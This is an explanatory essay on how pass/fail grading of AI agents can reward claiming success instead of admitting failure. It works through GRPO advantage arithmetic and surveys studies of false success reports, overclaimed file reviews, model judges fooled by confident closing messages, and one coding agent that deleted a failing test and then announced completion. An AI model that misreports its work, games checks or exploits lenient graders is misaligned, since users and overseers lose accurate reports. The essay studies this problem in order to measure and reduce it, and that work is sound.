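# How pass/fail grading rewards AI agents for claiming success instead of admitting failure

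## How is an AI agent graded pass or fail, and what happens to its report?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a command line, gets the result back as text, and uses it to choose the next step. When it stops, it writes a final report telling whoever set the task what it did and whether the task is done. Developers train agents by having them attempt many tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A common score is 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise.

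This score does not reflect whether an agent admits that it failed. A customer whose refund failed is much better off being told it failed than being told the money is on its way, because they can then call someone about it. Pass/fail grading can give both reports a zero, and a false claim that gets past the grader earns a 1. It seems plausible that this kind of training teaches agents to claim success they have not achieved, but most of the relevant training experiments use small models that answer or decline questions, not agents working through long tasks.

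### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer. In one of the shop's 115 tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has a document with the shop's rules and a set of functions for looking up and changing records, but it has to find out what she wants by asking her.

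The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't do both. In a good run, the agent looks up the order, tells her that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and gets her approval for the return. It then calls the function that files a return, giving it the order number, the item number and the card to refund. The function marks the order "return requested". The agent tells Davis that the return has gone through, she has no further requests, and the conversation ends.

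A program then computes the reward r as a product of two factors, each of them 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain strings of text, here "54.04" and "41.64". This string search is the only part of the score that depends on the agent's messages, and it doesn't check whether the closing statement is true. Suppose the agent quotes both figures but fails to file the return. It gets 0 whether it tells Davis that her refund is on its way or that it could not file the return.

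Later work has mostly dropped even the string search. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this benchmark, lists five possible criteria for success, including a check of the conversation against a written description, but its new telecom tasks check only the final state of the simulated phone and account. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to make such benchmarks broader and harder, notes that most tasks leave communication checks out of the main reward. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also dropped the string search in training. In *MUA-RL*, they trained agents on the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks but removed the requirement to mention particular facts, because they found that it interfered with learning the right tool calls. After that change, the wording of the closing message did not affect the score.

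Bug-fixing tasks work similarly. The agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the code, and must change the code to fix it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a widely used set of these tasks is graded. One group of tests fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Another group passes on the original code and should still pass after the change, which helps catch fixes that break something else. The agent isn't shown either group, and its change has to pass every test. The tests run only on the code, so what the agent writes about its fix doesn't affect the result.

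### What the score does to the model

An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of a run, for the result and not the steps. Binary grading is an outcome reward with only two values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics problems, also tried a reward after each step of the reasoning. *SETA* (2026), a project that builds practice tasks for command-line agents, gives a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. As a result, the share of tasks on which attempts got usefully different scores rose from 49% to 86%. This reward gives more information about the work, but an accurate report still earns no reward.

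Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and sampling from them, so its attempts at the same task can differ. Training slightly raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well and lowers it for those in attempts that scored badly. An outcome reward applies one score to the whole attempt, including the final report, and doesn't identify which steps were good.

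Most of this literature uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method with groups of 64 attempts. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used groups of 16 to train a reasoning model, and Zhao and colleagues used groups of 8 for their customer-service agents. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

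If one of a group of four attempts at the water-bottle task succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25.

| Attempt | What happened | Final report | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return filed | "Your return has gone through" | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Return filed for the wrong item | "Your return has gone through" | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | The function gave an error | "Your return has gone through" | 0 | −0.25 |
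| 4 | The function gave an error | "I could not file your return" | 0 | −0.25 |

The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which makes the advantages +1.73 and −0.58. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), an experimental study of when training produces bluffing, is among the papers that omit this division. Omitting it doesn't change the ranking within the group.

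A customer would want attempt 4 from an agent that had hit an error, but training discourages it exactly as much as attempt 3. Under this scheme, an admission of failure in a failed run can never be reinforced. The run's reward is 0, so its advantage, 0 minus the group average, is never positive. Claims of success can be reinforced because successful runs end with them too. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so in attempt 1 the sentence announcing success is reinforced as much as the tool call that earned the reward.

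The model won't necessarily claim success after every run. If it can tell its good runs from its bad ones, it might learn to claim success only after the good ones. But the reward gives it no reason to, and only experiments can show how often it does so in practice.

If all four attempts fail, the average and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for bug-fixing agents. Some failed attempts find the faulty code and gather useful evidence about it, while others achieve very little, but all of them get 0. The paper focuses on the wasted information about debugging, but information about the agents' reports is wasted too. A plain admission of failure would be most useful on tasks an agent nearly always fails, and binary grading gives almost no signal on those tasks.

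### Who or what does the grading

The grader is whatever assigns the reward. In practice, this is a check of the end state, a set of hidden tests, another language model acting as judge, or a person.

The shop's database comparison is an end-state check, and the bug-fixing tasks use hidden tests. Both are ordinary programs, and apart from the occasional string search neither takes the final report as input, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success. But they sometimes wrongly fail an agent. OpenAI had engineers review 138 bug-fixing tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so an agent could fix the bug, report that truthfully, and still get 0 because it had used another name.

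A model judge reads a transcript of the run and predicts whether the task succeeded. Developers use one where a direct check is slow, expensive or unavailable. In a live system it may be the only safe option, because testing the agent directly could mean issuing a real refund. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) give their judge the agent's actions, the tool results, the customer's replies and the final answer, so the agent's final report is part of the evidence. In a failure they describe, the agent verifies the customer's identity, explains a sensible plan and ends with a polished confirmation. The booking has failed with an error, but the judge passes the run because the transcript reads well. For a related reason, DeepSeek-AI kept learned graders out of the reasoning part of its training. It had seen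 models learn to raise such a grader's score without doing the task better, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

People also read the report, and often little else. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers and programs were correct. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. More time and expertise presumably help. OpenAI uses trained reviewers to grade the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark, but it calls this approach resource-intensive, so it is hard to imagine using it to grade millions of training runs.

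So the report is invisible to the graders that are hardest to fool, and it carries the most weight with those that are easiest.

### Two ways to fail

There are four cases, depending on whether the agent did the task and whether it reported success. The numbers are the rewards under pass/fail grading, assuming the grader correctly fails undone work.

| | Report claims success | Report admits failure |
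|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | True success: 1 | Needless admission: 1 from a program that ignores the report, possibly 0 from a judge or person who believes it |
| **Task not done** | False success: 0 | Honest failure: 0 |

The terms in the bottom row come from Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In a false success, the final report claims the task was completed when it was not. One of Advani's examples is an airline agent that announces a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database has no record of it. In an honest failure, the agent says it could not do the task or hands the customer over to a human. Advani points out that the binary reward treats the two the same. They differ for the customer, because a false success looks like a solved problem until the refund fails to arrive.

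Real reports do not always fit into two columns. About a fifth of the failed runs that Advani sorted went into neither group. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review sets of files. It adds a separate category for reports that contain no false claims about how much the agent read but omit that it skipped some files.

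A false claim and an honest admission of failure both earn zero only if the grader catches the false claim. Suppose the grader in the earlier group of four is a model judge, and it passes attempt 3 because of the false report. The rewards become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the average rises to 0.5. The false claim now has an advantage of +0.5, while the advantage of the honest admission in attempt 4 falls from −0.25 to −0.5, although the admission itself hasn't changed. Even with a perfect grader, an agent that is unsure of its work may gain by claiming success, depending on how likely the work is to be right.

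Attempts 2 and 3 are both false successes, but the agent had different evidence in each. Its claim in attempt 3 was a bluff, because the function had returned an error, so the agent had good reason to doubt the claim and could have admitted the failure. In attempt 2, it sent the wrong item number and got a normal confirmation, which is closer to an honest mistake.

Most measurements record false claims of success without judging intent. Advani compares the agent's final statement with the state of the database. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's report with the log of what it did, so an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is overclaiming even if its conclusions are correct. They state that their criterion requires no inference about intent.

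Evidence about what a model "knew" is harder to find. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that an agent that has just presented unfinished work as finished will typically admit it immediately if asked, which is consistent with bluffing. But its author has not seen these models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, and leaves open whether the knowledge was readily available to the model when it wrote the report. Bottman and Oblomkov provide more direct evidence from a much simpler setting. They trained a small model on logic puzzles until it nearly always gave the verdict that was rewarded without proof, yet a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still pick out the right answer.

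## When is a false claim of success worth more than an honest admission?

Suppose an agent has finished working on a task and doubts that the result is right. It can claim success or admit failure. Let q be the probability that the work is right, given what the agent knows when it reports, and let u be the probability that the grader passes a false claim. Assume for now that the grader passes every true claim and gives every admission 0. A claim then earns 1 with probability q because the work is right. In the remaining 1 − q of cases the work is wrong, but the claim still earns 1 with probability u. On average, it earns

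q + (1 − q)u

If the work has a 5% chance of being right and the grader passes one false claim in ten, claiming success has an expected score of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, while admitting failure scores 0.

The 0.145 is the sum of 0.05 from a lucky guess and 0.095 from a fooled grader. A perfect grader would remove only the 0.095.

A false claim that the grader catches scores 0, the same as an admission, so the agent loses nothing by making one. Claiming success therefore has a higher expected score than admitting failure whenever q or u is even slightly above zero, unless the developer rewards admissions or penalises wrong claims.

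### When both reports earn the same

The assumption that an admission earns 0 is often wrong. If a program checks only the end state, and the agent has finished working and only has to write its report, then the report can't change the result. A false claim and an admission have the same chance of passing, even if the check is faulty and passes bad work. Bluffing therefore neither raises nor lowers the expected reward.

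Many agent benchmarks grade the final state of a system and rarely or never check what the agent says. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) grades 507 business tasks by comparing the final database with a correct one, and it also checks the final response on only 30 of them. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) also compares databases and checks the agent's language on only seven tasks. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. But Advani points out that the score comes from tests of the apps' state and does not depend on the agent's language.

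An agent can sometimes pass without changing anything. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline conversation that ended before the agent could make a booking. The run scored 1.0 because the correct outcome in the benchmark was to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. The agent would have scored 1.0 whether it reported a booking or a failure.

Admitting failure can lower an agent's expected score if it ends the attempt early. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on simulated shops, forums and ticket offices, with a limit of 30 or 40 actions per task and a "stop" action that ends the run. If an agent stops at action 15 to say that it is stuck, and the remaining actions would have given it a 20% chance of success, stopping lowers its expected score by 0.2. This is a reason to keep trying, not to lie, and it disappears once the agent has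 used its last action. Developers can also remove it by letting agents report problems without ending the run. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit*, sending a message never ends the run, so an agent can tell the customer that something has gone wrong and carry on working.

Guessing can also score better than admitting failure when a task asks for information, such as a price, as some *LoWAgent* tasks do. The grader checks the answer for the right value and rejects answers that also contain certain wrong ones, so an agent can't list every candidate. Replying "N/A" to an answerable question scores 0, while a guess scores q.

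Monjur and colleagues also include impossible tasks, for which "N/A" is the correct reply, so an agent can sometimes score by admitting that it found no answer. Suppose an agent has searched a shop and thinks there is a 60% chance that the item isn't stocked and a 10% chance that its closest match is the right one. Replying "N/A" has an expected score of 0.6, compared with 0.1 for giving the match. But an agent that fails a possible task and says so still gets no credit.

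Finally, the grader may read the report. A model judge or a person who reads "I could not do this" will presumably fail the run, even if the work happens to be right. The table compares the three kinds of grading for q = 0.05, assuming u = 0.10 for the judge and that the programs make no errors.

| What the grader checks | Admission earns | Claim earns | Gain from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state only, after the work is finished | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
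| The answer itself | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A transcript that includes the report | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

### The argument from exams

The best-known version of the incentive argument is about answering questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

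Their formal result covers any grader that gives only 0 or 1 and gives 0 to every abstention, such as "I don't know". If the test-taker knows this rule but not the right answer, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one must be right, so at least one has a probability above zero of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above 0, while abstaining scores 0.

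The proof doesn't establish how large the advantage is. If the model knows nothing about a birthday, a guess has an expected reward of 1/365, or about 0.003. If a model trained with GRPO made a group of eight random guesses at that birthday, there would be about a 2% chance that any of them was right. In the other 98% of groups, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. So a model can learn to guess very slowly even when guessing has the higher expected reward. If each guess had a one-in-three chance of being right, far more groups would contain both right and wrong guesses for the model to learn from.

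Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025 to see how common this scoring is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 bug-fixing problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a model judge scores replies to real users' requests out of 10. Even so, its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

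This survey covers only what leaderboards feature. One of the two leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four other widely used benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and mathematics. It also notes that even a random guess has a real chance of scoring on a multiple-choice test, but when the model must write its own answer or program, guessing beats declining only if the model has some idea of what might be right.

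A benchmark score isn't a training reward, so the survey doesn't directly show what models were trained on. Kalai and colleagues connect the two through competition. A model that always guesses will score higher on nearly every prominent benchmark than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so a developer who wants to top the leaderboards has a reason to prefer the one that guesses. For agents the connection is often more direct, because developers train them on tasks with the same kind of pass/fail check, and sometimes on the benchmark tasks themselves.

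### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want to change the existing benchmarks rather than add more tests for made-up answers. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. That penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9.

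"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives two reasons for stating the penalty for wrong answers openly. When the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one looks better can depend on the penalty the test's designers chose. Stating it lets a single model adjust to each penalty and do best at all of them. The paper also proposes stating the penalty in mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because all the tests that reward guessing easily outweigh a separate honesty test.

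A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls these stated rules "open rubrics". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes its scoring: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. This is the earlier rule on a different scale. Each new score is the old one multiplied by 1 − t, plus t, so the best choice at any level of confidence stays the same. At t = 0.75, for example, the scores 1, −3 and 0 become 1, 0 and 0.75.

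So far, models follow such rules poorly. In the *Nature* paper's case study, as Moon reports it, four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that abstained every time. Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain and almost completely ignoring the value of t. These tests only prompted the models, and a model trained under such a rule might learn to follow it.

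Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties depend only on the final answer, not on how a model divides probability among the possible answers. For example, two models might each give the right option a probability of 40%, but one puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% and 39% on them. Burns proposes a score that gives the first model −0.19 and the second +0.12. Calculating it requires a probability for every possible answer, which is easy to get on a multiple-choice test but very hard to get for a long agent task.

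A more basic problem with using open rubrics for agents is that a program that only compares databases can't distinguish an admission of failure from a claim of success, so it can't reward the admission. The benchmark would first need a way to record admissions, such as the "N/A" reply in *LoWAgent*.

### An agent can check its work

A model that answers a question from memory gets one try, and often can't find out whether it was right. An agent can run a test, look up the order it has just changed, or try again, but these abilities don't necessarily remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues considered a simpler case, in which models can search for answers they don't know, and argued that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, adds that some questions have no available answer however well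 a model searches or reasons. Its remedy is for models to abstain when they are uncertain.

Pass/fail grading does reward an agent for checking its work, as long as the agent has time to act on what it finds. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having fixed a bug, and it can run a test that reliably shows whether it has. If the test fails, the agent tries again and succeeds half of the time, which raises its overall chance of success from 50% to 75%. But pass/fail grading gives no extra reward for a check whose only use is to make the agent's report accurate.

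Now suppose the agent has run out of time and its last test has failed, showing that the work is wrong. Then q is 0, and the value of claiming success falls to u. If the grader never passes a false claim, the claim is worth nothing, and the agent loses nothing by admitting failure. But if the grader passes a tenth of false claims, the claim is still worth 0.10.

If we treat an agent's whole run as the "answer", the formal result about abstention implies that attempting a task has a higher expected score than declining it, as long as some run the agent could make would succeed. It doesn't imply that an agent gains by lying about a run that has already failed.

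In bug-fixing tasks, the agent can write its own tests but can't run the hidden ones, so it often can't be sure that its fix works. Submitting a doubtful fix scores better on average than submitting none. But the agent would get the same score if it attached a note saying "I am not confident that this works", so it has an incentive to submit the fix but none to hide its doubt. The exam argument applies much more fully to an agent whose product is an answer, such as one that researches a question on the web, and to any agent whose grader reads its report.

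All this assumes that agents check their work when they can. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) compared the closing reports of ten models, acting as agents in simulated physical environments, with the true state of those environments. For each model, between 65% and 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. These agents may have misread what they saw, so this isn't proof of bluffing. But an agent won't necessarily check its work just because the task allows it.

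### Does the model have to do this sum?

The calculations above describe what a rational score-maximiser would do, but a language model may not be one. Moon has some direct evidence of this. Moon showed the small models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models only had to compare the probability with the rule's threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

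Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, more generally, that a trained model doesn't usually come to want reward. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do that, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot need not think about the reward. On this view, "a claim is worth 0.145" describes the scoring system and may not correspond to anything in the model.

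I find this convincing as a point about motives, but the incentive argument doesn't depend on the model having one. Suppose a model is unsure of its work on many similar tasks, and it claims success in half of its attempts and admits failure in the other half, roughly at random. With the same q and u as before, the claims average 0.145 and the admissions 0, so the overall average is 0.0725. Training makes the claims more likely because they are above this average and the admissions less likely because they are below it, without the model having to calculate anything.

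*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a model could score well in training because it pursues reward for its own sake, follows a collection of learned habits, or has some unrelated long-term goal. So if a trained model bluffs, we can't conclude that it wants a high score.

Thinking about training this way also changes the picture when the two reports tie. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that spread during training even though the reward never mentions them. Their central equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, is

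ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how much of the trait an output has, ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability, and ΔT is the change in the trait's average level after that step. If outputs with the trait tend to become more likely, for whatever reason, the trait's average level rises.

In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing. The developers never rewarded it for agreeing, but agreeing had coincided with being right often enough for the model to learn to do it.

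Announcing success could spread in the same way. In the earlier group of four attempts at the water-bottle task, the advantages of the three runs that claimed success add up to +0.25, while the single admission has an advantage of −0.25. On balance, this group pushes the model towards saying "done", even though the database check didn't cover the reports.

Soubki and colleagues did not study claims of success, so this is an extrapolation from their result. Error messages could also limit an agent's habit of claiming success, because they often appear in failed runs and usually don't appear in successful ones. If the model already tends to admit failure after an error, training will mostly reinforce claims of success that follow runs without errors, and the habit may never spread to failed runs.

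## How often do agents claim success after failing?

Agents often claim success after failing, but published rates range from about 2% to more than 75%. Most of that spread comes from what the studies count and what they divide by. Some divide by failed runs only, and others by all sessions, including those in which the agent succeeded.

### Failed customer-service runs

The largest sample, Advani's, has 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard. The agent failed the benchmark's own check in 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the failures with a program that searches the agent's last message for stock phrases. It counts "successfully", "has been" and "all set" as claims of success, and "I cannot", "unable to process" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human as an honest failure. It labels a message ambiguous if it contains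 phrases of both kinds or neither.

| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The phrase search counts an agent that ends with "shall I proceed?" as an honest failure, even though the agent has admitted nothing. But a person who checked 200 of the failed runs agreed with the program's label on 91.5% of them, so the labels at least follow Advani's definitions fairly well.

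Surprisingly few telecom failures, only 15 of 442, ended in a false success. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer holds the phone, so if the agent announces that mobile data is working again, the customer can look and reply that it isn't. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to take its word.

A second party who can check the work may keep agents honest, but Advani has only one domain of this kind and treats the pattern as a hypothesis. Troubleshooting a phone differs from editing a booking in other ways, and agents failed only half as often in telecom (11% of runs, against 22% in the other two domains). It's also possible that the customer's reply mostly prevents mistaken claims of success, since an agent that has just read "it still doesn't work" has direct evidence that it failed.

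False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, around 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but Advani found that in its false successes this reasoning mostly consisted of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, using the "success" or "fail" status that agents write to its database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them. The other two, which sometimes wrote "fail", claimed success in 1,425 of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (75.8%). They reported success 2,014 times in total, and 71% of those reports were wrong.

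The 75.8% leaves out 1,042 runs from the two designs that stopped without writing any status. If all of those runs failed, including them lowers the share of failures with a false claim to about 49%. The models were also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), and they failed most of the tasks they claimed to have finished. The result is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on a list of phrases.

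### Can another model spot the false claims?

Advani also tested how well five model judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, detect false successes in 295 τ²-Bench runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating, which Advani combined into a suspicion score.

The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

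Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score of any combination of judge and instructions, 0.640, when Advani deleted the agent's closing message. It scored only 0.576 with the message left in. Checklists and turn-by-turn instructions didn't help much. Even when Advani gave Sonnet the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, it scored 0.632.

Advani attributes this to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. A second comparison, between false successes and honest failures, supports this explanation. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that tracked only the outcome would have an AUROC near 0.5. The judges' AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed 70% to 82% of the time. If a developer used one of these judges to assign rewards, an agent that had failed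 would usually get a higher reward by hiding the failure than by admitting it.

A much simpler program did better than any judge. It looks at which words and pairs of words appear in a run, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If reviewers checked only the most suspicious tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using this program and 13% using the best judge. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Advani trained the program on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges got no examples. The program's score fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

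These judges are also several generations old. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave the newer GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the record of the work behind it, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 79% of its flags were correct. A detector built on the same model, with detailed instructions on what to compare, found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. This task differs from Advani's because the judge checks each claim against a record instead of guessing whether the whole task succeeded. Even so, Advani's 0.65 ceiling doesn't establish a limit on model judges in general.

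### Files the agent never opened

An agent in τ²-Bench can't see the check that fails it, so it may not know that it failed. Smyth and colleagues measured whether an agent opened the files it was supposed to review, which is recorded in the agent's own context.

The OverclaimBench benchmark has five review tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service with 100 files and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models ran 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompt asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. The test for having read a file was very lenient, since a single line found only in that file was enough.

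In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Here is what those agents reported:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Doesn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admits the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4%. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

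Counting silence as misleading makes a big difference to how honest some models look. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 was never silent. It falsely claimed to have read everything in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok therefore looks far more honest than Opus if only explicit lies count, but less honest if silence counts too.

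The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 2% of the others, so the misses come from not reading. The false claim presumably doesn't cause any misses itself, but it keeps the user from finding out that the review was incomplete.

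The choice of denominator can easily mislead, as a follow-up experiment shows. Smyth and colleagues took six of the models and either required or forbade them to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of an agent that work on part of the task and report back. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the share of all reviews with misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%.

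OverclaimBench uses large, tedious collections of files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour, and its tasks were tuned mainly against Claude Opus. The 80% figure therefore describes jobs long enough that agents are prone to skip some of the files, rather than ordinary work. An agent that skips files may still produce a useful review, so these runs aren't all failures in Advani's sense.

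### Real coding sessions

For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from logs of programmers using coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 such sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own programmers. Zhang used a model judge to find "overselling", where the agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. The judge also marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to users.

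The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The often-quoted "around 2%" refers only to SWE-chat, the public collection. The rate across both collections is closer to 1%.

One of Zhang's cases is about as clear a bluff as these logs can show. A user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one of them to pass, so it deleted that test. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning, then wrote a summary announcing "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

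The 2% rate is so far below the benchmark rates mainly because Zhang divides by all sessions. Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of the failed runs but only 6% of all runs, because the agents usually succeeded. The severity requirement then removes many of the remaining cases. If only three in ten of Advani's false successes had been severe by Zhang's standard, the rate would have been just under 2% of all runs. The judge also had no hidden test to consult, so it would miss a fix that didn't work if the agent sincerely reported success and nothing in the transcript showed the failure.

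Yang and colleagues drew on the same public collection but got a very different number. They sampled 435 work reports, one per session, and compared every checkable claim with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims.

The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues set a much lower bar for what counts as an error. One error they describe elsewhere in the study is a report that 14 to-do items were pending when there were 10. To find out what kinds of errors agents make, they also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated how far the work had succeeded. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. The 339 claims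 are not a random sample, because users had to notice and challenge each one, so the 69% describes only the errors people catch.

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Claims of success | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani | Claims of success after failure | All 9,876 runs | 6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | 774 incomplete reviews | 80% |
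| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports on incomplete reviews | All 1,140 reviews | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any unfaithful claim | 435 coding reports | 37% |
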